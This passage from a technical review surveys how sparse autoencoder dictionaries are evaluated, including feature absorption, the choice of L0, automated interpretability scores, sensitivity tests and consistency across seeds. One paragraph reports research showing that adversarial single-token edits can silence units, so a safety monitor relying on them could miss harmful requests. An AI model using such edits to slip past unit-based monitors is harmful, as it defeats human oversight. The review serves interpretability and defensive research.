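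Absorption rates were higher in larger dictionaries and in sparser ones. The measure probably understates the problem, because it misses cases where the main unit fires weakly or where several units share the absorbed role. It also doesn't work after layer 17, by which point the model has moved the spelling information to another token. Karvonen and colleagues adapted it to cover partial and shared absorption and to work at every layer. Both versions test only spelling, so the rates may differ for other concepts.

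### Splitting and absorption

In a related effect called splitting, several specific units in a larger dictionary replace one general unit in a small dictionary. Chanin and colleagues found one unit for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with an uppercase "L". They don't consider this a serious problem, since both units are easy to identify. Absorption is worse for users because it creates exceptions they can't predict from the unit's label.

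In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) are more worried about splitting. If "punctuation" splits into units for commas, full stops and question marks, the dictionary no longer has a unit for the general concept, which the network may be using. They also describe composition, where a dictionary learns "red triangle" instead of "red" and "triangle", even if the network treats colour and shape separately.

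Whether a case counts as splitting or absorption depends partly on a threshold. Chanin and colleagues record a split when adding another unit raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. F1 combines the share of a unit's firings that are correct with the share of true cases it catches, and a perfect score is 1. In the toy pair, unit A catches half the mammals and scores 0.67. Adding unit B raises the score to 1, so this method would record a split and no absorption. If only 2 in every 100 mammals were pigs, A alone would score 0.99, the gain from B would be too small to count as a split, and the method could record 2% absorption. For an otherwise perfect unit, an exception must cover more than about 6% of the concept to count as a split. Many smaller exceptions can still add up to a high absorption rate.

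Dorrell's analysis suggests that the two are the same process. An absorbed general unit is another specific category, "mammals that don't have their own unit".

### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs change the training objective to discourage absorption. Bussmann and colleagues arranged 65,536 units in five nested groups, the smallest with 2,048. Each group has to reconstruct the input using only its own units, and the training loss adds up all five errors.

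Suppose the inner group of the toy dictionary holds only two units, for mammals and cars. With the faithful mammal unit, the group's average squared error is 0.4, the same as for the dictionary without a pig unit in the previous section. With the absorbed unit A instead, the group reconstructs nothing on pigs, so absorption now raises the error to 0.8.

At an L0 of 40 on Gemma-2-2B, the absorption rate was 0.05 for the Matryoshka dictionary and 0.49 for a standard BatchTopK dictionary. The Matryoshka dictionary needed one unit to identify a first letter, while the standard one needed three. However, it explained 70% of the variance, compared with 72% for the standard dictionary, and took about 50% longer to train. A researcher who needs reliable general units would probably accept those drawbacks, but the Matryoshka dictionary would rank second on reconstruction at equal L0.

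Nesting doesn't guarantee that units point in the right directions, though. In the toy example, tilting the mammal unit 32 degrees towards "pig" reduces the inner group's error to about 0.15. Dorrell derives the same effect for ordinary dictionaries, where the optimal "dog" unit takes on some of the labrador direction if there is no "labrador" unit. This may partly explain why studies on artificial data disagree about how well Matryoshka dictionaries recover features. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting doesn't ensure that the same useful units reappear when L0 changes.

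Jin and colleagues instead penalised pairs of units with similar directions, calculating the penalty across a whole batch of inputs. This reduced absorption without harming reconstruction, but Matryoshka dictionaries still had less.

### When L0 is wrong

A dictionary can also be too sparse for the number of features present. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, built artificial data with 50 features, of which 11 were active on average, and trained BatchTopK dictionaries with different L0 values. With an L0 of 11, the dictionary learned the features exactly. With an L0 of 5, its units mixed features that tended to occur together.

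A dictionary that can use only five units at a time to represent eleven features can lower its average error by mixing them, so that each unit carries a little of the features that usually accompany its own. The mixed dictionary had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true dictionary held to the same L0 of 5. A plot of reconstruction against sparsity, the usual way to compare designs, would therefore lead researchers to reject a perfect dictionary at that L0.

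Better training wouldn't fix a dictionary whose L0 is too low. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that the true dictionary is then not a local minimum of the error, so training moves away from it. In a smaller experiment with five features and a true L0 of 2, they started training from the correct dictionary and set L0 to 1.8, and the units still came to mix features. Features that tended not to occur together were also mixed, but with a negative sign, so a unit for French poetry might include a small negative component for Harry Potter.

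An L0 of 18 also produced mixed units in the 50-feature experiment, because the extra active units allow degenerate solutions. Many units were still correct, however, whereas an L0 of 5 affected every unit. Lowering L0 from 20 to 11 during training led to the right features, but raising it from 2 to 11 did not fully correct the errors.

The true L0 of a real model is unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose an indirect check. They average the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of decoder directions, because units that contain the same extra features should overlap more. On the artificial data, this average was lowest at the true L0. In the toy pair, it is 0 for the faithful dictionary's three live units and 0.24 for the absorbed dictionary's, so the lower average identifies the correct one. This works only because the toy features are at right angles. If a network's own mammal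 and pig features overlapped, choosing the lowest average could reject the correct dictionary.

In dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the average rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Performance on a set of over 100 classification tasks also peaked near 200. Many public dictionaries have an L0 below 100, so the researchers concluded that most are too sparse. For one Gemma layer, the average was nearly flat over a wide range of L0, so they recommend the check mainly for ruling out clearly wrong L0 values. At an L0 of 750, some units seemed to fire too often and others too rarely, so there may be no single L0 that suits every unit.

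Choosing the right L0 doesn't remove absorption either. The true L0 of the toy data is 1.4, and the absorbed dictionary's L0 is below that.

### Optimal codes and trained ones

Other recent theory asks when a general unit should replace specific ones, the reverse of what happens to the pigs. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, consider a family of concepts such as fruits. Each has a shared direction of length one plus its own part of length α, at right angles to everything else. If k fruits are active at once, a dictionary can use k specific units, with no error and a penalty of λk. It can instead use one "fruit" unit, with a penalty of λ and a squared error of α²k. The single unit is cheaper when

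λ > α²k/(k − 1)

With α² = 0.5, the threshold is 1 for two active fruits and 0.625 for five. If only one fruit is active, the general unit is never the better choice. TopK dictionaries trained on artificial data of this kind switched close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings.

Zhang and colleagues also call this absorption, but Chanin and colleagues measure a different event. The specific units disappear in Zhang's fruit example, while in Chanin's spelling example they remain and the general unit develops exceptions. Absorption rates from different papers are comparable only if they measure the same event.

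These results describe the best possible dictionary, which training may not find. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 SAEs on artificial nested features. None recovered the full set of features or merged them as the theory of optimal codes would suggest. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but the typical cosine similarity between a feature and its closest unit was only 0.5 to 0.7, and about ten times as many units were active as there were features present. Dorrell's test on GPT-2 small is more encouraging for the theory, but it checked a condition that is necessary, not sufficient, for a dictionary to be optimal.

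### Choosing an L0

The best L0 also depends on what the dictionary is for. As Gao and colleagues raised L0, explanations based on token patterns got worse, but single units identified known concepts better and had more concentrated effects on the output. These trends stopped holding as L0 approached the number of dimensions in the layer, where many units fired on a large share of inputs.

The best L0 also differs between studies of the same model. For Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found the cleanest first-letter units at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the earlier layers and 50 to 100 in the later ones, whereas an L0 of 200 worked best on the broader set of classification tasks. The two studies used different dictionaries, which may explain some of the gap.

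Even with known features, the best L0 can depend on what is measured. *SynthSAEBench* scores the units' directions separately from their firing, and the L0 with the most accurate directions need not be the one with the most accurate firing. At a higher L0, units catch more of the cases they should but also fire on more that they shouldn't. The true L0 of 34 is also not an obvious target for the benchmark's recommended dictionaries, which have 4,096 units for 16,384 features. A dictionary that perfectly represented only a quarter of the features would have an L0 below 34.

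Researchers therefore have to justify their choice of L0, since neither a lower nor a higher value is better in general. Karvonen and colleagues recommend testing new designs at several values between 20 and 200. If a paper reports results only at an L0 of 40, readers can't tell whether its conclusions would hold at 80 or 160.

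## Does a unit fire for one concept, and every time that concept appears?

Reconstruction and sparsity scores describe a dictionary as a whole. They leave open whether a unit labelled "text in French" fires only on French text, and whether it fires on all of it. Two measures cover these questions:

firing precision = (firings where the concept is present) / (all firings)

sensitivity = (firings where the concept is present) / (all inputs where the concept is present)

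A unit with low precision also fires on other things, and one with low sensitivity misses cases. Many papers call sensitivity "recall".

In the toy pair, the faithful dictionary's mammal unit fires on all eight mammals and on nothing else. The absorbed dictionary's unit A fires only on the four dogs, so for "mammal" it has a precision of 1.0 and a sensitivity of 0.5. But these scores depend on the label, which we chose in advance. If we had labelled A "dog", as its firings suggest, both scores would be 1.0.

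| Unit | Label | Firing precision | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful mammal unit | mammal | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Absorbed unit A | mammal | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Absorbed unit A | dog | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Absorbed unit B | pig | 1.0 | 1.0 |

If each unit's label is based on the unit's own firings, the two dictionaries will therefore get the same score. To find the fault, a researcher has to choose the concept independently of the unit.

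Either measure alone can also accept a bad label. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) gives the example of a neuron that fires on cats and dogs. Everything it fires on is an animal, so the label "animal" gets perfect precision although it is too broad. The neuron fires on every dog, so the label "dog" gets perfect sensitivity although it is too narrow. (That paper treats the label as a prediction of the neuron's firing, which swaps the names of the two measures.)

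Precision also depends on how common the concept is in the test data. Suppose a unit fires on 90% of French texts and 1% of all others. If half the test texts are French, its precision is 99%. If only one in a thousand is French, its precision is about 8%, because it fires on about 11 non-French texts for every French one. Many of the tests below use roughly equal numbers of positive and negative examples, so a good score on them doesn't mean that most of a unit's firings in ordinary text are on the concept.

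### How a language model scores a unit

A dictionary can have a million units, far too many for people to label and check. Researchers usually rely on automated interpretability scoring, which works as follows:

1. Run the network on a large body of text and collect passages on which the unit fires, often the strongest ones.
2. Show these passages to a language model, the explainer, which writes a short description of what they have in common.
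3. Collect new passages, some on which the unit fires and some on which it doesn't.
4. Give the description and the new passages to a judge, which is a second language model or the same one again. The judge predicts where the unit fires.
5. Score the unit by how well the predictions match its real firing.

In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues draw the firing passages in step 3 from a range of activation strengths, add random passages as controls, and report the judge's accuracy. Other versions ask the judge for something different. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, compare four:

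| Version | What the judge does | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Says whether the unit fires anywhere in a passage | How well the answers separate firing passages from silent ones |
| Fuzzing | Says whether the marked tokens in a passage fit the description | How well the answers separate correct marks from incorrect ones |
| Simulation | Predicts the unit's strength on every token | Correlation between predicted and real strength |
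| Purity | Grades how well each passage fits the concept | Whether the strongest firings fall on the passages that fit |

The first three versions measure the description and the unit together, so a low score may mean the unit has no clear theme or the explainer described it badly. A high score means someone could predict the unit's firing, at least on passages like those tested.

On the toy pair, the explainer would receive only dogs as examples for unit A and write "dogs", and the judge would be right on all ten inputs. If the explainer wrote "mammals", which is the feature the network actually has, the judge would wrongly predict that A fires on the four pigs, and the score would be lower.

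### What the test passages leave out

Choosing only the passages where a unit fires most strongly can hide its weaker firings. If a unit fires strongly on dogs and weakly on a mixture of other things, the top examples will all be dogs, even if weak firings are nine tenths of the total. The explainer will then describe the unit as "dogs", and only a test that includes weak firings can show that this description covers a small part of what the unit does.

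A test may never include a unit's rare triggers. If 2% of a unit's firings have some second cause, a test with ten firing passages will miss that cause about 82% of the time. Passages that contain the concept but don't activate the unit are even harder to find. Suppose one passage in a thousand contains the concept and the unit is silent on half of those. Ten random controls would then include a missed case only about once in 200 tests. Detection therefore measures precision much better than sensitivity, and a unit with many exceptions can get a high score under a general label.

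Detection also doesn't measure how strongly a unit fires. A unit that fires at 10 on dogs and at 0.1 on cars counts as firing on both, although its effect on the reconstruction is a hundred times larger for dogs. Simulation compares strengths, but the judge must predict the unit's activation on every token.

Finally, the passages may share something other than the concept in the label. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) discusses units that seem to detect backtracking, where a model abandons one line of reasoning and tries another. Such passages often contain the word "wait", and a unit can be responding only to that word. It would then fire on "Please wait by the entrance", but not when a text changes plan without using the word. The researchers removed the cue words from reasoning texts and tested whether dictionaries could still detect backtracking. Two kinds of dictionary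 that encode one token at a time detected under 5% of cases. A dictionary trained on activations averaged over longer stretches of text detected 66%, so the activations still contained information about backtracking.

Wang and colleagues' own automated score is the harmonic mean of the share of firing passages that the description fits and the share of silent passages that it doesn't fit. A description so vague that it fits everything scores 0, whereas ordinary accuracy would give it 50%. But their method still sorts passages by whether the unit fired, so "dogs" would still count as a perfect description of unit A.

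### How much of the score comes from the procedure?

In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) asked how well a simple rule could do on these tests without seeing any description. He studied fuzzing results for 500 units of a GPT-2 small dictionary on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing units. In passages where the unit fires, the test marks the tokens on which it reaches at least 30% of its maximum in that passage. In passages where it does not fire, the test marks random tokens, as many as the average number on which the unit fires at all in the firing passages. That average includes tokens below the 30% threshold, so the non-firing passages get more marks, 3.6 on average against 1.9.

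A rule that only counts marks can exploit this. When Chen supplied the number of marks that the silent passages had, the rule reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language-model judges. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of firing passages and the share of silent passages classified correctly. A version that inferred the number from the marks themselves scored 0.902 on 500 further units, compared with 0.844 for the judges. On a small sample of units from a Gemma model, comparing this version with the judges was inconclusive.

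The judges don't seem to have used the shortcut, since the one Chen retested scored the same after it was removed. The descriptions are also informative. On fresh passages cut at random points, a different judge's predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the unit's actual activations when it was given the right description, and 0.01 when it was given another unit's. So the scores aren't meaningless, but 0.84 is hard to interpret when a rule that involves no reading can get 0.97. Chen recommends reporting the best such rule next to every score. He did not find that the shortcut changes which units or dictionaries rank higher. SAEBench avoids this problem because its passages have no marks.

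Van der Ben and colleagues measured how much scores change with equally reasonable choices of the body of text, the random draw of examples, the explainer and the wording of the description. They compared these effects with the effect of switching between three dictionary designs. On the small model Pythia-160M, the draw of examples accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores, and the design for less than 7%. The design's largest share was 11%, for detection on the larger Apertus-8B, where the body of text accounted for 50%. For simulation, detection and purity, the ten best units on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as chance would predict, or less.

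They conclude that differences in scores between papers may reflect the procedure instead of the dictionaries. This warning is fair, but the variance figures describe the scores of single units, and an average over a few hundred units is much steadier. Average detection scores on Pythia-160M ranged only from 0.655 to 0.688 across four bodies of text, although average simulation scores ranged from 0.567 to 0.705 across the same texts. A small share of variance from design could also mean that the three designs are about equally interpretable. The result counts most strongly against using a single run to pick the "most interpretable" units for further study.

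The score also depends on which language model explains the units and which one judges the explanations. Delisle and Tan scored 100 important units from a Pythia-1.4B dictionary with Qwen and Mistral, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The average was 0.551 when Qwen explained and Mistral judged, and 0.669 for the same units when the roles were swapped. Removing the dominant direction before training, the change they were testing, raised the score in both arrangements, but by 0.18 in one and 0.07 in the other. Comparisons that use the same two models in the same roles are therefore safer than comparisons across papers, and swapping the roles is an easy check.

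### Testing sensitivity on new text

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, test directly for missed cases by generating texts on which the unit should fire. They collect the ten short passages that activate it most strongly and five more sampled in proportion to activation strength. They show all 15 to GPT-4.1-mini and ask for ten new texts of the same kind. The unit's sensitivity is the share of new texts on which it fires.

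The language model never sees a written description of the unit. If it did, the unit's failure to fire could mean that the description was wrong. In early trials, adding a description also made the unit less likely to fire. Tian and colleagues think the descriptions were sometimes too general.

They applied the test to a dictionary of about a million units for Gemma 2 2B, and most units did well. Of the 1,347 units with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 (under 2%) had 0.2 or less. Poor sensitivity was therefore uncommon among these units, but the automated score could not be used to identify which ones had it. The correlation between sensitivity and the automated score was only 0.24. Units with high sensitivity and a low automated score usually looked interpretable on inspection, which suggests that the automated score was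 wrong.

A low sensitivity could also mean that the generated texts were poor. Human raters checked this by comparing 62 generated texts that had failed to activate a unit with passages that had activated it, without knowing which kind of text they were judging. They rated 79% of the failed texts "indistinguishable" from the unit's real examples, and gave the same rating to 83% of passages that had activated the unit. The sample is small, but it suggests that in most of the failures the unit missed a valid example.

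Sensitivity fell as dictionaries got wider. Across the Gemma Scope dictionaries for the same layer, average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000 units and 0.85 to 0.87 with a million. The same trend appeared in smaller dictionaries of seven designs, including the Matryoshka dictionaries, which are meant to avoid the problems of scale. Absorption, which is also more common in wider dictionaries, is one likely cause. At a given width, dictionaries with a higher L0 had higher sensitivity.

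The averages at the two widths cover different fractions of each dictionary, which weakens the comparison. Tian and colleagues excluded units that fired fewer than 15 times in 2 million tokens, and units that often stopped firing when the passage was shortened. This removed 51% of units at the smaller width and 79% at the larger one. The remaining units are probably simpler than the excluded ones, so the true decline could be larger, but nobody has measured those.

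The method would also give unit A a perfect score. A's examples are all about dogs, so the language model would write more texts about dogs, and A would fire on every one. The test can catch exceptions that fall inside the range of a unit's examples. A unit for words starting with S that skips "short" could fail the test, because "short" is a natural word to include in a new list of S words. But when a unit doesn't fire for a whole recognisable category, its examples suggest a narrower concept, and the test measures the unit's sensitivity to that narrower concept.

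### When a fixed budget keeps a unit silent

In a TopK dictionary, a unit can stop firing even if its own score hardly changes. Suppose K is 2 and three units have scores of 5.0, 2.1 and 2.0. The first two fire. If rewording the input sentence changes the last two scores to 2.0 and 2.1, the third unit fires instead of the second.

In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o paraphrase passages, then counted how often a unit that fired on the original also fired on the paraphrase. They trained TopK dictionaries on GPT-2 small with three widths and three values of K. The table gives the averages for "rare" units, meaning those that fire on 0.5% to 5% of inputs.

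| What varied | Settings | Sensitivity of rare units |
|---|---|---|
| Active units per input (K) | 32, 64, 128 | 0.645, 0.591, 0.497 |
| Width of the dictionary | 3,072, 6,144, 12,288 | 0.575, 0.589, 0.570 |

A larger budget made rare units less reliable but improved reconstruction, with the squared error falling from 1.35 to 0.89 at the greatest width. Width made almost no difference to the reliability of rare units. Units that fire on at least half of inputs stayed reliable throughout.

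Allowing more units to fire causes more of them to drop out when the text is paraphrased, because scores lie closer together further down the ranking. At K = 32, the last unit to fire scored less than 0.01 above the next one on about 10% of inputs, but at K = 128 this happened on 54%. Small changes in wording can then reorder the units near the cutoff. In a dictionary with K = 128, the firings closest to the cutoff disappeared after paraphrasing 94% of the time, and those furthest above it 0.6% of the time.

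Raising K adds firings to the count, and the added firings are the weakest ones. The average can therefore fall even if no concept is caught less often than before, so a lower average doesn't necessarily mean that previously reliable units have gone silent. Some drops may also be correct, because a unit for a particular word should stop firing when a paraphrase replaces that word. The test also averaged activations over a whole passage before encoding them, although the dictionaries had learned from single tokens.

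Huang and colleagues found a partial remedy. They added a training term that, when a passage is paraphrased, keeps the units that were active on the original ranked above their nearest competitors. On held-out passages, this raised the sensitivity of rare units from 0.467 to 0.555 with almost no loss of reconstruction. It made no real difference on Gemma-2-9B, where fewer inputs had many units near the cutoff.

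These results seem to contradict those of Tian and colleagues, who found that width lowered sensitivity and a higher L0 raised it. The two studies used different kinds of dictionary at very different sizes, which alone may explain the disagreement. They also started from different firings. Tian and colleagues generated texts mostly from a unit's strongest examples, where a higher L0 makes the unit more likely to fire, while Huang and colleagues counted every firing, including the marginal ones that a higher K adds. If this difference explains the disagreement, both results could be right, and a reported sensitivity is hard to interpret without knowing how strong the original firings were.

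Small changes made on purpose can have much larger effects. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for single-token changes that alter which units fire. They could replace most of the units that fired most strongly on a text, and silence or activate many of the individual units they targeted. A simple classifier reading the network's own activations could still tell, for instance, whether the text was a harmful request. A safety monitor that relies on units could therefore miss something that the network still represents.

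Ordinary synonyms were less disruptive. Replacing one word with a synonym changed roughly 30% of the most active units, but never switched off the few strongest units that Li and colleagues tracked. This fits the finding that units firing well above the cutoff tend to stay active. However, the classifier checked only one broad concept per dataset, and a new word does bring some new information, so some of the change in active units may accurately reflect the new word.

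### One word with several meanings

Paraphrase tests keep the meaning fixed and change the words. In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) do the reverse, using 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. The word has the same meaning in both sentences in half of the pairs and different meanings in the other half, as with astronauts in "space" and the "space" between someone's teeth. For each pair, they check whether the same unit fires most strongly on the word in both sentences.

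Recall is then the share of same-meaning pairs that have the same strongest unit. Precision is the share of pairs with the same strongest unit that also have the same meaning. Specificity is the share of different-meaning pairs that have different strongest units. All three need to be high. A dictionary that activated units at random would have nearly perfect specificity, because two random units almost never match. A dictionary whose strongest unit identified only the word would have a recall of 1, a precision of 0.5 and a specificity of 0. Its F1 score would still be 0.67, so F1 can be fairly high even when the units don't distinguish meanings at all.

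On GPT-2 small, dictionaries with the original ReLU design had the best F1 scores, followed by JumpReLU and then TopK. One would expect the opposite order from reconstruction and sparsity, which the newer designs were meant to improve. The result is only modest evidence against the newer designs, because the TopK dictionaries had 96 to 384 active units per token, far more than most researchers use, and by default the dictionaries were trained on text from the same dataset as the test.

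Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that looking only at the strongest unit is a further limitation. That unit may respond to grammar or to the word itself, while a weaker one separates the two meanings correctly. A unit that responds to the word "space" in any sense would count as an error here, even if the network has exactly that feature.

### Reading a concept from a few units

Sparse probing starts with a concept that people have labelled, so it does not rely on descriptions of the units. Karvonen and colleagues compare each unit's average activation on texts with and without the concept. They keep the k units whose averages differ most, train a linear classifier on those units alone, and measure its accuracy. They test k = 1, 2 and 5, and focus on k = 1 because a single unit per concept is easiest for people to use.

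In the toy pair, the faithful mammal unit identifies mammals perfectly. In the absorbed dictionary, neither A nor B alone can beat always answering "mammal", which is right for 80% of inputs, but together they reach 100%. So far, the method distinguishes the two dictionaries at k = 1 and shows that the absorbed one has spread the concept over two units.

But the car unit alone also reaches 100% in both dictionaries, even though it is not a mammal unit, because every input on which it does not fire is a mammal. The same can happen with real data whenever something else occurs with the concept. If all the French texts in a test are news articles and all the others are computer code, a unit for news will identify French perfectly. A high score at k = 1 shows that an observer can read the concept from one unit on this data, which is the first of the four claims. To support the second claim, that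 the unit matches the network's own feature, a researcher would have to break the association, for example by testing the unit on French code and English news.

Large dictionaries also make chance matches more likely. Among 65,000 units, the best one for a given concept may fit a small labelled sample well by accident. Choosing units on one set of texts and measuring their accuracy on another removes much of this effect, but it can't remove an association present in both sets.

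### Matching units to human annotations

In images, an editing model can break such associations by changing one attribute and leaving the rest of the picture alone. Klotz and colleagues used this to test dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 units trained on the image models CLIP and DINOv2. Their labels came from two public collections, one of bird photographs annotated for 312 attributes, such as a striped belly, and one of everyday scenes with 80 kinds of object.

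They first matched units to attributes by comparing the images on which a unit fires with the images that have the attribute. The simplest match is the single unit with the highest F1 score. Since several units may share an attribute, they also built small groups, as follows:

1. Choose the unit that best fits the images with the attribute, giving more weight to precision than to sensitivity.
2. Set aside the images that this unit already covers.
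3. Choose the unit that best fits those that remain.
4. Stop when another unit no longer improves the F1 score of the group, or when the group reaches a maximum size, which was three in the main experiments.

A group counts as firing if any of its units fires. In the absorbed dictionary, the group of A and B matches "mammal" perfectly. Group matching is therefore a fair test of whether the dictionary contains the concept, but a perfect group score can hide absorption. Reporting the single-unit score as well would show the difference.

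Groups matched the annotations better than single units in every design. All the dictionaries scored well below a classifier trained directly on the image model's activations, so the activations contained attribute information that neither single units nor small groups captured. To compare dictionaries of different sizes, Klotz and colleagues subtracted the score of an untrained dictionary of the same size, because larger dictionaries get more matches by chance.

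They then tested the matched units on 2,933 pairs of bird images and 2,534 pairs of scenes. In each bird pair, an image generator had replaced one attribute with another, for example a solid breast with a spotted one. In each pair of scenes it had removed one kind of object. If the matching is right, units for the new attribute should switch on and units for the old one should switch off. The score is

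perturbation score = (net share of pairs in which the added attribute's units switch on) − (net share in which the removed attribute's units switch on)

"Net" means that switching off counts as −1. If the units for "spotted" switch on in 40% of pairs and never switch off, and the units for "solid" switch off in 30% and never switch on, the score is 0.4 − (−0.3) = 0.7. For the scenes, only the removed object counts.

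Wider dictionaries sometimes matched the annotations better but responded worse to the edits. For TopK dictionaries on birds, the matching score rose with width up to 2,048 units, but the perturbation score peaked early and then fell sharply. On the everyday scenes, the matching score rose with width for all four designs and then levelled off. The perturbation score also rose at first, then fell in the wider TopK and BatchTopK dictionaries. For JumpReLU, it fell only at 4,096 units. Matryoshka dictionaries kept improving up to 2,048 units, although their scores were lower overall.

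One plausible explanation is that a wide dictionary has more units for things that often appear with an attribute. A unit for one species of bird can match "spotted breast" well if that species usually has one, but it need not switch off when an editor changes only the breast. Klotz and colleagues raise this general possibility but did not test it for particular units.

Their advice to use moderate dictionary sizes may not carry over to language models, where dictionaries are far larger and the number of concepts is unknown. The edits were also imperfect. When reviewers blindly rechecked bird pairs that had passed the automatic filter, they rejected about 11%. Bad edits would lower every dictionary's score, but they wouldn't obviously lower the scores of wide dictionaries more.

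## Would another training run find the same units?

An SAE begins training with random weights, which the computer generates from a number called a seed. If two runs use the same network, text and settings but different seeds, a unit that appears in only one of them depends partly on chance. Seed consistency, also called stability, is how far the runs find the same units.

### Why equal scores allow different units

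In the toy layer of dogs, pigs and cars, two runs can get the same scores with different units. Every dictionary in the family from the faithful one (δ = 0) to the absorbed one (δ = 1) rebuilds all ten inputs exactly. All but the fully absorbed one also have an L0 of 1.4, because the mammal unit and the pig unit both fire on pigs. A TopK SAE with K = 2 has no penalty on total activation, so its loss is zero for every dictionary in the family, and which one a run reaches depends on its starting weights.

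In real training, runs can also disagree because the loss has many local minima (dictionaries that no small change would improve), and different runs can settle in different ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, attribute the disagreement they found to these minima. A dictionary with fewer units than the network has features must also leave some features out, and if several are equally common, different runs may omit different ones.

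In statistics, a model is identifiable if enough data leaves only one possible answer. For a dictionary, this means every run that fits the data must find the same directions, ignoring their order, length and sign. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt a theorem that gives two sufficient conditions. The dictionary must never produce the same output from two different lists of activations that each have k or fewer non-zero entries, and the data must include enough varied combinations of features. Any two dictionaries that meet the first condition and rebuild such data exactly, with at most k active units per input, then have the same directions. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg prove a broader version, in which no other dictionary can rebuild rich enough data exactly with fewer active units, and one with fewer units in total must have at least twice as many active on some inputs.

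The toy data are not rich enough to single out the faithful dictionary within the family, because p never appears without m. Adding one input with activation p, such as a plastic pig, would be enough. The faithful dictionary would reconstruct it exactly, while in every other member of the family the pig unit would output p + δm, which gives a squared error of δ².

Trained dictionaries fall well short of these conditions. They don't reconstruct exactly, and the theorem that Song and colleagues adapt relies on a specially chosen set of inputs. If k units are active at a time, the size of that set is k times the square of the number of ways to choose k units from the dictionary. For 16,384 units with 20 active, that is about 10¹³³ inputs. Far fewer may be enough in practice, but only experiments can show whether separate runs agree.

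### Matching units between runs

The order of units in a dictionary is arbitrary, so researchers first have to pair them up. They usually compare decoder directions by cosine similarity, in one of two ways:

- **Best match:** pair each unit with the most similar unit in the other dictionary. Several units may get the same partner.
- **One-to-one matching:** use the Hungarian algorithm to find the pairing with the highest total similarity, in which no two units share a partner.

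Paulo and Belrose found that the two methods give nearly the same results. Researchers then report either the share of units whose similarity exceeds a threshold, often 0.7 (an angle of about 45 degrees), or the average over one-to-one pairs:

mean matched cosine = (1/n) × sum over the n pairs of |a·b| / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Song and colleagues call this average the PW-MCC, for pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient. Here are the scores for the live units of the toy pair:

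| Matched pair | Cosine of decoder directions | Cosine of encoder directions | Correlation of activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammal unit and A | 1 | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Pig unit and B | 0.71 | 1 | 1 |
| Car unit and car unit | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The mean matched cosine is 0.90. At a threshold of 0.7, all three pairs count as shared, even if the encoder directions must also meet it. Reporting only that every live unit recurs would hide the fact that one dictionary has no mammal unit. The pair whose activations differ most, because A's unit does not activate on pigs, still has a decoder cosine of 1.

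The treatment of dead units matters too. If the dead units' directions are unrelated, including them lowers the mean from 0.90 to about 0.68.

The same threshold can fail to detect that one run's units are a rotation of another's. Suppose one run learns two features at right angles, and another learns the same pair rotated by 45 degrees. Each unit in the second run mixes both features equally, but its best match in the first run has a similarity of 0.71, which passes. With three features, a rotation can lower every unit's best match to 0.67, which fails. So whether a mixture counts as a shared unit can depend on how many features it mixes.

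A match above 0.7 usually means that two units behave alike. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) compared dictionaries from several seeds. When they rotated one dictionary at random, none of its units matched another dictionary's at 0.7. Between unrotated dictionaries, the activations of matched units had a median correlation of 0.90.

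### How many units recur

Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs with 32,768 units each on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order. They counted a unit as shared between two runs if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction both gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Two of these runs shared 42% of their units. For Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 units, 30% were shared. About 35% of the units in a typical Pythia run appeared in none of the other eight.

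Many of the unshared units were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. Its description had a detection score of 0.87, but its similarity to its partner in the other run was only 0.10. Shared units scored higher on average, but another run may not find the same unit even if its description is good. Any single run therefore misses concepts that people would recognise. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a complete list of the network's features.

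Song and colleagues reply that high consistency is attainable and that the field should make it a priority. They argue that if units change from run to run, other researchers cannot reproduce findings about them, and the units have to be labelled again each time. Their TopK dictionaries reached a mean matched cosine of 0.82 on Pythia-160M and 0.79 on Gemma-2-2B. These are best cases, because they chose the settings with the highest consistency for each design. Common units were much more consistent than rare ones. On Pythia-160M, the average similarity was 0.96 for the 33 units that fired most often and 0.51 for the 127 that fired least.

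The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to. A mean cosine of 0.82 measures average similarity, not the share of units that match, although about 83% of Song and colleagues' pairs did have a similarity above 0.58. Their dictionaries were half as wide as those of Paulo and Belrose, came from a different part of the network, and did not have to match on encoder directions. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap in narrower dictionaries and in those with fewer active units.

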